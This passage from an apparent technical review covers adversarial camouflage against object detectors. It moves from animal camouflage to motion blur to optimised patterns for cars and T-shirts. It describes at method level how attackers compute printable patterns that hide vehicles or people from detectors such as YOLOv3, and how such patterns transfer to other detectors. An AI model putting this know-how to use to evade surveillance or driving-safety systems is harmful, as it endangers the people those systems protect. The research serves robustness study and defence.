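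Different observers also rely on different cues. When Taylor and colleagues varied colour, size, pattern and shape separately, newly hatched chicks responded most to colour and then to size. *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy* also found that colour alone gives some protection to spiders that mimic ants imperfectly. But in *Pattern Matters in the Aposematic Colouration of Papilio polytes Butterflies*, Lim, Chan and Monteiro (2024) put out paper butterflies with the same colours in different arrangements and concluded that arrangement matters too. The networks in the table above lost little accuracy without colour, so the markings that fool a bird may not be the best for fooling a network. Birds also learn from their mistakes, while most deployed networks don't change until someone retrains them.

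Disruptive colouring instead uses strongly contrasting patches to create false edges that break up an animal's outline. According to the theory, which *Disruptive Colouration and Perceptual Grouping* traces to Thayer and Cott, a predator may see the parts without grouping them into one animal. The aim is to hide the true shape, without necessarily suggesting another.

*Dissociating the effect of disruptive colouration on localisation and identification* (Sharman, Moncrieff and Lovell, 2018) tested whether disruptive colouration hides where an animal is or what it is. In the experiment, 25 people briefly saw animal shapes on a leafy background and were asked which quarter of the screen the animal was in and whether it was a predator or prey. On a contrasting background, they located plain and patterned animals equally quickly. But they needed about 37% more viewing time to identify animals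 whose patches had enhanced edges, meaning a lighter outline around light patches and a darker one around dark patches. Ordinary disruptive patches didn't increase the time needed for identification on that background.

In a detector, box confidence and class probability reflect the same distinction. Even in animal camouflage, the effects of a disruptive pattern's details are hard to predict. *Camouflage Using Surface Disruption* predicted that disruption at the corners would protect moth-like targets better than disruption along the edges, but its field experiment found no difference in how many survived bird predation.

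### Ambiguous patterns and computed ones

An ambiguous pattern brings a second class's score close to that of the correct class. In the worked example, "butterfly" led "robot" by 0.5, and a change of 0.8 was enough to reverse the order. An attacker using such a pattern can expect more errors, but can't predict which frames they will occur in or, if the classifier has many labels, what the wrong label will be.

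An attacker can compute a pattern that produces a particular wrong label. The attacker calculates how each part of the pattern affects the scores, then adjusts it until the chosen label's score is well above all the others from many angles. If the butterfly score rose to 6.0 in the example, its probability would be about 0.98, and the turn that raised the robot score to 2.3 would lower that probability only to 0.97. The 3D-printed turtle that was classified as a rifle was made this way. The attacker can predict the label only for the network used in the calculation, unless the pattern also works on other networks.

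An attacker can choose which wrong label a network gives by writing a word on the object, without any calculation. The same word can work on many networks if they were trained to connect images with text, which Inception V3 and YOLOv3 were not. Butterfly paint isn't tied to one network either, but its effect is much harder to predict. Xi and colleagues had to run the classifier to learn that the orange robot would pass for a butterfly and the black one would not.

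## Can movement alone hide an object from a detector?

Movement can make a detector miss an object that carries no pattern. It blurs the image and turns the object into poses that rarely appear in training photographs. Xi and colleagues credited flapping with hiding their robots from YOLOv3, although they could not separate its effect from other causes in their videos. Later tests suggest that blur alone can reduce a detector's accuracy by between a third and three quarters, but most of those tests blurred the whole picture, which a single moving object cannot do.

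### How long is the smear?

While the shutter is open, each pixel adds up the light that reaches it, so a photograph is an average of the scene over the exposure. If a black wing covers a pixel for a fifth of the exposure and bright sky covers it for the rest, the pixel will be four fifths as bright as the sky. The blur in the GoPro dataset, a standard set of blurred images, was produced artificially by the same kind of averaging. According to *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026), each blurred image is the average of 3 to 21 successive frames of video shot at 240 frames per second.

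The length of the smear follows from simple geometry. An object that crosses the line of sight at speed v moves a distance v × T during an exposure of T seconds. Seen from a distance d, that is an angle of v × T ÷ d radians, which the lens turns into pixels:

blur in pixels = f × v × T ÷ d, where f = (frame width in pixels ÷ 2) ÷ tan(field of view ÷ 2)

Suppose a wing tip swings smoothly 10 cm to each side of its middle position, 15 times a second. Its top speed is 2π × 0.10 × 15, or about 9.4 metres per second. At that speed, it travels about 3.8 cm in a 1/250-second exposure. If the camera is 3 metres away and its 1920-pixel-wide frame spans 60 degrees, f is about 1,663 pixels and the smear is about 21 pixels long. At 1/1000 second, the smear would be about 5 pixels long.

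These assumed values are close to those of a real robot. *Development of flapping wing robot and vision-based obstacle avoidance strategy* (Park et al., 2023) describes one with a 27 cm wingspan that beats its wings 25 times a second through 40 degrees. If 40 degrees is the full sweep of each wing, the tips reach about 7.4 metres per second and would smear over about 16 pixels in the same photograph.

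Moving the camera back shortens the smear but shrinks the object by the same factor. Recognition depends more on how far the object travels during the exposure relative to its size or the size of its markings, and neither camera distance nor zoom changes that ratio. Small markings therefore lose contrast first. A painted dot 2 cm wide that travels 3.8 cm covers any one point for at most about half of the exposure, so it loses about half its contrast. Orange and black stripes, each 2 cm wide, would blend into an almost even brown if they lay across the direction of movement, but would stay visible if they lay along it. Fast flapping can therefore weaken the effect of butterfly paint on the wings, so an attacker can't assume that combining paint with movement adds their effects together.

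### Why a beating wing leaves two edges

A wing slows down towards each end of its stroke, stops and turns back, so it spends most of its time near the ends. If it swings a distance A to each side, n times a second, its speed at position x is 2πn√(A² − x²). The time it spends in a thin strip of width dx is dx divided by that speed. It crosses the strip twice per beat, and a beat lasts 1/n seconds, which gives:

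share of time in the strip = dx ÷ (π√(A² − x²))

This is the arcsine distribution, which is lowest in the middle and rises steeply at both ends. The wing spends only a third of its time in the middle half of the stroke, and about a fifth in each of the two end tenths. In an exposure that lasts a whole beat, the wing tip leaves two fairly dense bands with a fainter smear between them. In the example above, the bands would be about 111 pixels apart, and a detector would receive two soft edges instead of one sharp wing. The derivation assumes a smooth swing. Park et al. found that their robot's wing angle was similar to a curve of this kind over a beat.

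In the example, a full wingbeat takes 1/15 second, which would be a long exposure in daylight. An exposure of 1/250 second covers only 6% of a beat. In that time, the wingtip blurs across 21 pixels in mid-stroke but only about one pixel at the end of the stroke. If frames fall at random points in the beat, the wing is moving at less than half its top speed in a third of them. Flapping alone would therefore give a detector regular, fairly sharp views of the wings, and the body may stay sharp throughout.

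The frame rate can disrupt this pattern. If a wing beats exactly 15 times a second, a camera recording exactly 30 frames per second captures it at the same two points in every beat. The wing moves equally fast at both points, so it could be badly blurred in every frame or sharp in every frame, depending on when the recording started.

### What does blur do to a detector?

The most careful study of the problem is Sayed and Brostow's *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection* (2020). They focused on blur from a moving camera and tested a Faster R-CNN detector on three sets of paired sharp and blurred images. These sets had no hand-drawn boxes, so they used a stronger detector's boxes on the sharp images as the correct answers. The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5.

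| Image set | Sharp | Blurred | Blurred, after deblurring software | Blurred, detector retrained for blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoPro | 35.9 | 19.6 | 2.2 | 28.2 |
| RealBlur | 42.4 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 36.4 |
| REDS | 42.0 | 24.4 | 31.8 | 32.6 |

Blur lowered the original detector's score by 32% to 45%. Retraining on artificially blurred photographs recovered about half of the loss. The version in the table first estimates the kind of blur and then picks a network trained for it. Deblurring the image first helped on only one of the three sets, and it made detection far worse on GoPro.

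Some of the apparent damage came from the labels. Suppose an object 20 pixels wide slides 20 pixels to the right during the exposure, and the label still marks its starting position. A 20-pixel box in the middle of the smear overlaps the label by only 0.33, so it counts as a false detection and the object counts as missed, although the detector found it. Sayed and Brostow moved the labels to the object's average position during the exposure. Training without this correction lowered scores by up to 8 to 10 points under the heaviest blur. They also trained detectors to draw a box around the whole smear, and found that correcting the labels helped more than any of their other remedies.

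Deblurring has produced better results in later work. *UAV Video Deblurring via Motion-Aware Diffusion* (2026) reports that RT-DETR, a fast transformer detector, scored 21.5% AP on blurred drone video and 33.8% after one deblurring method was applied. Methods that use several neighbouring frames can recover detail that a single frame has lost, which may explain the difference.

The losses can be larger for small flying objects. In *Impact of Adverse Weather and Image Distortions on Vision-Based UAV Detection*, Munir and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to find drones and then blurred the test images with a filter. Their abstract reports that heavy blur lowered the best detector's mAP by 77.0 points. But *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) quotes their YOLOv5 result as a fall from 95.6 to 21.9, which is 73.7 points, or 77%, so the abstract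 probably gives a percentage as points. Adding distorted images, including blurred ones, to the training data recovered 44.9 points for YOLOv5, so much of the weakness came from training on sharp images.

"Heavy" blur also means different things in different tests. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much two popular sets of artificial distortions change an image. Both sets grade motion blur from 1 to 5. At level 3, the signal-to-noise ratio was 20.2 decibels in the first set and 27.7 in the second (lower means more damage). Level 1 in the second set left the image unchanged. *OD-VIRAT* (2025) reports that DETR fell below 10% mAP on surveillance images at blur level 5, but readers can't compare that result with another study's level 5 without knowing which filter each study used.

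Real footage avoids this problem but has others. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (Feng and Zhou, 2026) used driving footage from an ordinary camera and an event camera with the same view. Each pixel of an event camera reports changes in brightness as they happen, so there is no fixed exposure during which a moving object can blur. The table shows the share of medium-sized objects that a detector found with each camera.

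| Light | Speed in the image | Ordinary camera | Event camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Nearly still | 43% | 66% |
| Low | Over 20 pixels per frame | 19% | 60% |
| Good | Nearly still | about 77% | 83% |
| Good | Over 20 pixels per frame | 11% | 39% |

Blur could explain the results in low light, because cameras lengthen the exposure in the dark. The results in good light are harder to explain, because exposure blur can't account for the event camera's fall from 83% to 39%. Fast objects must have been harder to find for some other reason too. Perhaps many of them were passing close to the car and partly out of view. That group contained only 114 objects, and the speeds combine the object's movement with the car's.

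Blur from a moving camera is also easier to study than blur from a moving object. *BOCCHI* (Chen et al., 2026) describes the existing data on partly blurred images as insufficient and provides 633 real photographs in which people marked the blurred areas. A detector that loses 40% of its score when the whole image is blurred might lose less when the background stays sharp, or more if it was trained only on sharp objects against sharp backgrounds. The published figures don't show which of these happens.

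### Computed blur and shaken cameras

An attacker can also design motion blur to mislead a network. In *Watch Out! Motion Is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) started with a sharp photograph and treated its most prominent region as a moving object. They replaced each pixel with a weighted mix of its neighbours, then adjusted the weights and how far the object and background seemed to move until a classifier gave the wrong label. The result looked like ordinary motion blur, and deblurring networks removed it less successfully than other kinds of blur. But the attack edited a stored image. A real object would have to move in a way that produced the same mixture of pixels, and the attack allowed mixtures that no simple movement would create.

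Other researchers have blurred the image by disturbing the camera, so the object itself can stay still. Many cameras have a stabiliser, which senses shaking and shifts the lens or sensor to cancel it. Sound can disrupt the stabiliser's motion sensor, so the stabiliser corrects for shaking that never happened and blurs the picture. Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026), in *Giving AI a Headache*, describe a 2021 attack of this kind that succeeded nearly 100% of the time. In their own test they used a webcam without a stabiliser, and the share of confident detections by YOLO11 fell by nearly 10% at the most effective pitches. They had fixed the webcam to the loudspeaker, so the test doesn't show whether the effect would work from a distance. Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, have since used simulated blur of this type against trackers.

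### Unusual poses

A flying robot that banks or rolls shows the camera views that are rare in photographs. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect of unusual views using 3D models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles. Inception V3, the classifier that later labelled the painted robots, was right for 83% of ordinary views. When software placed the objects at random angles and positions, Inception V3 labelled the median object correctly in only 3% of images. Turning a correctly labelled object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could change its label. Of the poses that fooled the classifier, 75.5% also fooled the detector YOLOv3.

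The 3% figure exaggerates the everyday risk, because the random poses included upside-down buses and objects very close to the camera or far from it. Newer networks also do better. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on very large collections of images were quite robust. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) reported that one such network failed on 14.5% of random poses.

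Ollikka and colleagues then gave people and networks a choice of two labels for each picture of a rotated object. People with unlimited time got 98.9% right, Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, and the best network without a language model 70.1%. About half of the rotated pictures were included because they had fooled a similar network, which put the networks at a disadvantage. On the other half, the best network scored 82%. When people saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy dropped towards the networks' level.

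A moving object can't easily stay in a pose that the detector misses. A robot that rolls through an awkward angle in a tenth of a second spoils only three frames of a 30-frame-per-second video, and the next frame may show it clearly. Blur is often intermittent too. *LOVON* (2025) describes a running legged robot whose onboard YOLO detector missed a visible target in many frames. Replacing the most blurred frames with the last good one raised the share of usable frames by about 25%.

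### Hidden from one system, exposed to another

A single-frame detector relies on shapes and textures, both of which movement degrades. A motion detector instead finds changes between frames. The simplest kind subtracts each frame from the next, which cancels out a still background and leaves anything that moved.

A faster object is harder for the object detector to recognise but easier for the motion detector to notice. In the photograph described earlier, a robot flying past at 5 metres per second smears over about 11 pixels during the exposure, and it moves about 92 pixels between frames taken 1/30 second apart. If the robot hovers with its body still, the object detector gets a sharp image of the body, while the motion detector registers only the wings.

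Motion detection shows that something moved but not what it was, so swaying branches can trigger it. When the camera moves, the whole background changes too, and the software has to correct for that. The two approaches work best together. Feng and Zhou found 76% of all objects when they merged the boxes from their ordinary and event cameras, compared with 60% from the ordinary camera alone and 74% from the event camera alone. An object that relies on speed to hide would have to evade both.

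### What animals do about movement

Some animals appear still while they move, an effect called motion camouflage. The pursuer stays on the straight line between its target and a fixed point, such as a bush behind the pursuer. The target always sees the pursuer in front of the bush, and the pursuer only seems to grow larger. In 2003 Mizutani, Chahl and Srinivasan reconstructed the flights of competing dragonflies in three dimensions and found paths that fitted this pattern. The same year, Anderson and McOwan had people shoot at approaching missiles in a computer game. Missiles that used motion camouflage got closer before the players fired.

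A drone could approach a fixed camera along the same kind of line. It would barely shift sideways between frames, which would make it harder to detect by its motion. It would also hardly blur, so an ordinary object detector would receive a sharp, steadily growing image of it. Motion camouflage therefore defends against motion detection but could make recognition easier.

Motion dazzle is the idea that bold stripes make it hard to judge a moving object's speed or direction. Navies painted ships this way in the First World War. Experimental evidence is mixed. Stevens and colleagues reported in 2011 that people playing a computer game caught striped targets less often than camouflaged ones when the targets moved, but found the striped ones easily when they stood still. In 2021 Hughes and colleagues published results from a much larger game, with over 1.5 million targets, in which the targets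 that took longest to catch passed on features of their patterns to the next generation. The targets gradually lost their markings and came to match the background, the opposite of what the dazzle theory predicts.

A third strategy is to move like something uninteresting, as in the rocking of mantises that inspired Xi and colleagues. In 2016 Bian, Elgar and Peters described a stick insect that sways in the wind much as plants do. The resemblance fits the theory but doesn't show that predators overlook the insect. Mantises also sway from side to side to judge distances, so some of their rocking may have nothing to do with hiding.

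Nobody seems to have tested an object detector for any of these effects. Dazzle's effect on perceived speed would matter little to a detector like YOLOv3, which doesn't estimate speed. Dazzle might affect networks that estimate optical flow, the movement of each part of an image between frames. *How Do Neural Networks Estimate Optical Flow?* (de Jong, Paredes-Vallés and de Croon, 2020) found that one such network had learned motion filters like those in animal brains, so it might share some of the same illusions. The nearest test, *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* (2023), gives little support for that idea. It used simplified parts of the Rotating Snakes picture, a still image that appears to turn, to test networks that predict the next frame of a video. The networks predicted motion in the still pictures, but not consistently.

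### Has anyone optimised the movement itself?

Movement alone apparently cannot hide an object from a detector, although several groups have come close to doing this. Alcorn and colleagues used software to search for the pose most likely to produce a chosen wrong label, but each result was a single still image. Guo and colleagues adjusted a simulated shift within one photograph. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed pattern computed to make a driving system's 3D detector report a false path as the viewing angle changes. The attacker designs only the pattern, and the traffic determines the movement. Huang and colleagues filmed people walking, running and sneaking in patterned clothes, but only to check that the pattern still worked. Xi and colleagues did not compare flapping with other movements.

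To optimise movement, an attacker would search the flight paths and wingbeats that the robot can perform for the combination that makes the detector miss it in the most frames. A simulator would have to reproduce the blur as well as the pose. The best movement would also depend on the camera's exposure time, which the attacker doesn't control. If the exposure changed from 1/250 to 1/2000 second, the 21-pixel smear in the example would shrink to less than 3 pixels, and a movement chosen for its blur would lose most of its effect.

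## How is a camouflage pattern made to work from every side?

A pattern is easier to optimise than a movement, because the attacker can finish it in advance and test it in simulation. To make one pattern work from every side of a car, a program draws the car from many positions, runs a detector on each picture, and adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's average score. In simulation, the best recent patterns have cut the target detector's average precision to about 2%. They have worked less well when printed and against other detectors, and most physical tests used toy-sized cars with no reported movement.

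### From a flat pattern to a detector's score

The computation starts with a 3D model of the car and a flat image that holds the pattern. A surface map, also called a UV map, links each point on the car to a point in the image, much as a sewing pattern links flat pieces of cloth to a finished jacket. The map can stretch the pattern over curved panels such as wheel arches, and the printed version then will not match the one the program optimised. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, reduced this distortion by unfolding the surface outwards from a central point, although some distortion always remains.

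A renderer then draws the patterned car as a camera in a chosen position would record it. The program pastes the drawing onto a street scene and passes the picture to the detector, which returns a score for the car. A differentiable renderer can also calculate how each point of the pattern affected each pixel. The program combines this with each pixel's effect on the score to get the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each point became slightly brighter or darker. The program then shifts every point a little in the direction that lowers the score and repeats this from other camera positions.

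Differentiable renderers simplify light and shadow, so the cars they produce look less realistic. Liu, Yan and colleagues therefore used one only for the patterned panels. They rendered the rest of the picture with a physically based renderer, which simulates reflected light more faithfully but cannot supply gradients.

The averaging over views is expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. For a car, the objective is:

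choose T to minimise E[F(R(Θ, (M₀, T), S))]

T is the pattern and M₀ is the unpainted 3D model. Θ is the camera's position, given as a distance and two angles, and S is the scene, including its lighting. R is the renderer, which turns these into a picture, and F is the detector's confidence that the picture contains the car. E is the average over the camera positions and scenes that the attacker expects. The program cannot try every possible view, so at each step it estimates the average from a small batch of views.

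A pattern can have a low average score and still fail from some positions. If the car scores 0.1 from nine positions and 0.9 from a tenth, the average is only 0.18, but the detector will still find the car from the tenth. The optimisation also doesn't prepare the pattern for conditions that the attacker left out. The recent vehicle methods described below vary the angle and distance, and often the light, but their papers don't list motion blur among the simulated conditions, so a pattern's finer details may be lost when the car moves.

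### Smooth patterns and printable colours

If the program only minimises the score, it tends to produce fine, noisy patterns, which a camera blends into an even colour from a distance. Most methods therefore add a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring points. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, use total variation:

smoothness penalty = sum over all points of √((difference from the point below)² + (difference from the point to the right)²)

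In a black-and-white chequerboard with squares one point wide, nearly every point adds √2, or about 1.41, to the penalty. In a pattern with a black left half and a white right half, only the points along the boundary add anything. Removing the penalty lowered the team's success rate in simulation against unfamiliar convolutional detectors from 82% to 68%.

For their eyeglass frames, Sharif and colleagues also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The penalty for each point is the product of the distances between its colour and every colour on a list of printable ones. If the list contains greys of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a point at 0.5 adds nothing because one of its distances is zero, while a point at 0.7 adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.024. The full objective is the average detection score plus the weighted penalties. Several recent vehicle methods leave out the printability term, so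 printing may shift their colours.

### When two views disagree

Suppose a pattern has only two points, A and B, both visible from the front and from the side. From the front, brightening A raises the detector's score by 0.4 per unit of brightness, and brightening B raises it by 0.2. From the side, brightening A lowers the score by 0.3 per unit, while brightening B again raises it by 0.2. The gradients are therefore (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.3, 0.2), so changing B has the same effect in both views, but changing A has opposite effects. The table shows how the scores change if the program subtracts a whole gradient from the pattern, assuming the effects stay proportional.

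| Gradient used | Change in front score | Change in side score |
|---|---|---|
| Front only | −0.20 | +0.08 |
| Side only | +0.08 | −0.13 |
| Average of both | −0.06 | −0.025 |

The average gradient is (0.05, 0.2), which leaves A almost unchanged. Both views improve, but the front view gets less than a third of the improvement it would get alone. A real pattern has hundreds of thousands of points and many views, so the program can waste much of its computation on updates that cancel out.

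### From CAMOU to RAUCA

Early researchers could not calculate gradients through their simulators. CAMOU (2019) instead trained a second network to imitate the simulator and the detector together, then searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted score. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls it the first physical vehicle camouflage. A detector both places boxes and labels them, and universal physical camouflage (UPC, 2020) attacked both functions at once.

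According to Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) in *R-PGA*, later methods mostly made the simulated car more complete or more realistic. FCA (2022) covered the whole vehicle so that the attack would still work at long distances and when the car was partly hidden. DTA (2022) trained a network to reproduce effects such as shadows while still supplying gradients. ACTIVE (2023) changed how the pattern wraps around the surface so that one pattern could suit different vehicles. RAUCA (2024) added varied weather and lighting.

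Two teams with some members in common have compared these methods with their own. The first was Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*. The table gives YOLOv3's average precision on the car, in per cent, at an overlap threshold of 0.5. Both teams designed their own patterns to attack YOLOv3.

| Camouflage | Liang and colleagues, simulated | Lou and colleagues, simulated | Lou and colleagues, toy car |
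|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 52.5 | 91.3 |
| FCA | 52.6 | 49.8 | not tested |
| DTA | 54.5 | 34.6 | 83.3 |
| ACTIVE | 32.2 | 19.3 | 32.8 |
| RAUCA | 13.2 | 18.7 | not tested |
| RAUCA-E2E (2025 revision) | not tested | 11.2 | 34.5 |
| Gradient calibration | 2.2 | 12.1 | 56.2 |
| R-PGA | not tested | 2.3 | 28.4 |

The two simulations have very different clean baselines, perhaps because Lou's team included views from directly overhead, where a car is hard to recognise even in plain paint. Gradient calibration beat ACTIVE easily in both simulations but did much worse on the toy car, so a good simulated score is weak evidence that a pattern will work when printed.

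### Calibrating gradients across distances and angles

Liang and colleagues tried to fix both the disagreement between views and a problem caused by distance. A car three times as far away covers about a ninth as many pixels, so the picture supplies gradients for far fewer points of the pattern. The program then adjusts scattered points and leaves their neighbours unchanged. To fix this, the researchers copy each gradient to points within a set radius that received none.

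To handle conflicting gradients, the method ranks the views by how well the detector still finds the car, starting with the hardest to fool. It subtracts from each later gradient the part that repeats or opposes the earlier ones, then averages the results. If the front view is the harder one in the two-point example, the side gradient becomes (−0.14, 0.28). The combined update lowers the front score by 0.10, compared with 0.06 under plain averaging, but lowers the side score by only 0.009. The method therefore favours the harder view, and a strong enough conflict would raise the side score.

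The fix for distance helped more than the fix for disagreement. Without either fix, the camouflage left YOLOv3 with an average precision of 11.8%. The distance fix alone lowered it to 3.5%, the disagreement fix alone to 8.6%, and the two together to 2.2%.

These simulated results come from a full circle around the car at eight camera heights. The attack was weakest at ground level, where the detector's average precision was 12.5%, compared with zero at camera elevations of 15 degrees and above. The team attributes this to the tyres, which are visible to a low camera, carry no camouflage and are strong evidence of a car. The attack is therefore less of a threat to driver-assistance systems, whose cameras are usually low. At 60 degrees, YOLOv3's average precision was only 45.3% even on the plain car, so the pattern does not account for all of the attack's apparent success from above.

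For the physical test, they put printed patterns on 1:24 scale models of an Audi and photographed the models from three heights and three distances. The detector again did better on the low views. They report no test on a full-size or moving car.

### Rebuilding the car from photographs

Most of this work uses CARLA, a driving simulator with a limited set of vehicles and idealised lighting. R-PGA can instead start from photographs of the real object. It uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft, translucent blobs and adjusts them until the rendered views match the photographs.

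In ordinary splatting, a blob's colour can change with the viewing direction, which helps to reproduce reflections. This is a flaw for camouflage because the optimisation can give the same door one pattern from the left and another from the right, and a printed sticker can't show both. Lou and colleagues separate the surface colour from the surface's shininess and the light falling on it. The program changes only the surface colour and can render the car under different lighting. A second network redraws the background to match.

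An average can hide views where the camouflage works badly, so the program also keeps a running difficulty score for each combination of angle, distance and lighting, and trains more often on the difficult ones. With the settings used, if there were only two combinations, scored 0.9 and 0.1, it would choose the harder one 69% of the time. Across six detectors, the full method reduced the detectors' average precision to 6.8%. The figure was 12.6% without the separation of colour and light, and 9.7% without the extra training on difficult views.

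The physical test used a 1:24 scale Audi with printed stickers, photographed about 1,200 times per method under three levels of light. The camera was 20 to 50 cm away, which corresponds to about 5 to 12 metres for a real car. R-PGA lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 91.3% to 28.4%, and its best result was 18.5% in normal light. It beat the best rival, ACTIVE, by 4.4 points. The paper reports a lead of 6.1 points because it treats RAUCA-E2E, which did slightly worse than ACTIVE, as the best rival.

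The camera also looked down at the toy from 30 or 60 degrees. Liang's team had found such views easier to attack than low ones, so the attack may have worked better here than it would against a camera at bumper height. Lou's team describes no movement and tested the toy only against YOLOv3. Full-size tests seem to be rarer, though *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) put a printed pattern on a real Audi to attack systems that combine several cameras.

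### Patterns that look natural to people

Patterns optimised only against a detector are often garish. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in photographs in the style of either their immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as grass or water. The training objective has separate terms for preserving the vehicle's shading, matching the borrowed style and lowering the detector's score. On ordinary photographs, the edits lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 85.6% to between 15% and 17%. In a survey, people chose these vehicles over those from two rival methods as the better match to the intended style 53% of the time when the style came from the surroundings and 85% when it came from the scene.

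However, each edit is for one photograph from one viewpoint, and the team acknowledges that the method does not model 3D shape. Nothing ensures that the pattern on a car's left side fits the one on its bonnet. Their physical test also avoided this problem, because they projected 15 edited images onto printed models 18 cm long in a nearly dark room and photographed them from close to the projector. They report 100% success, but at unusually high confidence thresholds of 0.948 and 0.806. Some vehicles may have scored 0.5 to 0.7, and a system with a threshold of 0.5 would have detected those.

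Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, use a 3D model. They first compute a pattern that resembles typical street backgrounds, then alter it to draw a vision network's attention away from the car. Another network, trained on naturalness scores from GPT-4o, penalises patterns that look odd. Volunteers rated the result 6.0 for naturalness, against 3.7 for FCA and 2.4 for CAMOU. The naturalness terms weakened the attack. In simulation, YOLOv8's average precision was 21.8% with them and 12.4% without them, compared with 55.6% for the plain car.

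The experiment tested the street-coloured pattern before any optimisation against a network, a control that most camouflage studies lack. This unoptimised pattern lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 47.9% to 24.7%, and the finished camouflage lowered it to 13.7%. Repainting the car in background colours therefore accounted for about two thirds of the total effect on Faster R-CNN, and about a third on YOLOv8.

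The camouflage worked poorly in the physical test. On a toy truck photographed on asphalt, it raised YOLOv8's score from 0.739 to 0.838, making the truck easier to detect, and lowered GroundingDINO's score only from 0.922 to 0.802. The paper still describes the method as effective in the real world, partly because maps of the networks' attention showed less focus on the truck.

### Why other detectors still find the car

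The gradient reflects the weaknesses of one network, so a long optimisation can exploit quirks that other networks do not share. Zhang, Chen and colleagues give this explanation for poor transfer between networks in *PhyCamo* (2025), and they randomly transform the input images during optimisation to make such quirks less useful.

The gap varies a lot. The gradient-calibration pattern left YOLOv3 with an average precision of 2.2%, the transformer detector DETR with 6.3% and the two-stage detector Mask R-CNN with 28.1%. R-PGA did better against most ordinary detectors, but on two larger models it lowered average precision only from 89.9% to 74.2% for DINO and from 93.9% to 67.5% for GLIP. Lou and colleagues present this as a successful attack, although both models still found the car in most of the simulated views.

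An obvious remedy is to optimise against several detectors at once, but their gradients can conflict, just as those from different views can. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured this conflict with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. (The front and side gradients in the two-point example have a similarity of about −0.5.) They chose four detectors with dissimilar gradients: YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. Pairing two closely related detectors had worked much less well, and adding a fifth barely helped.

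The method also divided the pattern into small squares and reconciled the detectors' gradients within each one, because two detectors' gradients may be similar on the roof but conflict on a door. It gave more weight to detectors that were harder to fool. It also weakened the features inside the networks and covered random areas of the pattern during optimisation, so that the attack would not depend on a few spots.

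The table shows how often the camouflage lowered the detector's confidence below 50%. The physical target was a 1:18 scale model, and the team reports no movement.

| Detectors | Simulated | Scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four used in the optimisation | 77% | 66% |
| Other convolutional networks | 82% | 73% |
| Other transformer networks | 80% | 71% |

The pattern did slightly better against detectors the team had not used than against the four it had, perhaps because some of those four were harder to fool. This is the best evidence here that a camouflage can transfer to other detectors. However, the success rate also counts any photograph in which the plain car would have scored below 50%, so the pattern's own effect may be smaller than the rate suggests.

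Parts of the car without a pattern also limit transfer. Tyres, windows and lights remain visible, and a detector that relies on them more than the attacker's chosen networks do may still find the car despite the pattern. The attacker can test a pattern on many public detectors beforehand, but cannot tell whether it has fooled the camera's detector without access to the camera's output.

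## How does a pattern keep working on a person who walks?

A fixed surface map can place a pattern correctly in every view of a car because the panels keep their shape, but clothes change shape with every step. A fold hides a strip of the pattern and brings the parts on either side together, and trousers stretch over a raised knee and hang loose behind it. An arm swinging across the chest covers part of the print, and each pose exposes different amounts of skin, hair and shoe. An attacker can prepare for this by using expectation over transformation to optimise the pattern's average performance across many cloth shapes and body poses. The best recent patterns hide a walking person from the detector they were computed for in most frames, but at least one works much better when the wearer stands still.

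### Bending the pattern with the shirt

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, designed the shirt that predates the painted robots. They filmed people moving in a T-shirt printed with a chequerboard, because software can find the corners of the squares easily. Matching up to 128 corners between two frames showed how far those points of the cloth had moved. For the cloth between the corners, they used a thin plate spline, a formula that bends a sheet smoothly so that chosen points land in chosen places:

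shift of a point = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + sum over all corners of cᵢ × U(distance to corner i), where U(r) = r² log r

The first three terms move, stretch or slant the whole shirt, and the sum adds local bends. The program solves for the constants twice, once for horizontal shifts and once for vertical shifts. It then bends the candidate pattern the way the real shirt bent, and adjusts the pattern to lower the highest "person" box score, averaged over about 1,500 video frames.

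The finished pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in 74% of frames when the team added it to test videos digitally, and in 57% when someone wore the printed shirt. Without the spline, the figures were 48% and 37%. An earlier patch, which its designers had tested on cardboard, hid the wearer in 24% and 18% of frames when used on a shirt. The confidence threshold was high, at 0.7, but the detector still found over 97% of people in normal clothes, so few of the misses would have happened without the patterns.

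The spline helped most where the cloth bent but stayed in view. It raised the success rate from 27% to 53% for a crouching wearer and from 52% to 63% for one running in place, but only from 26% to 32% for one sitting down. Xu and colleagues attribute the poor result for sitting to occlusion, which bending the pattern cannot fix.

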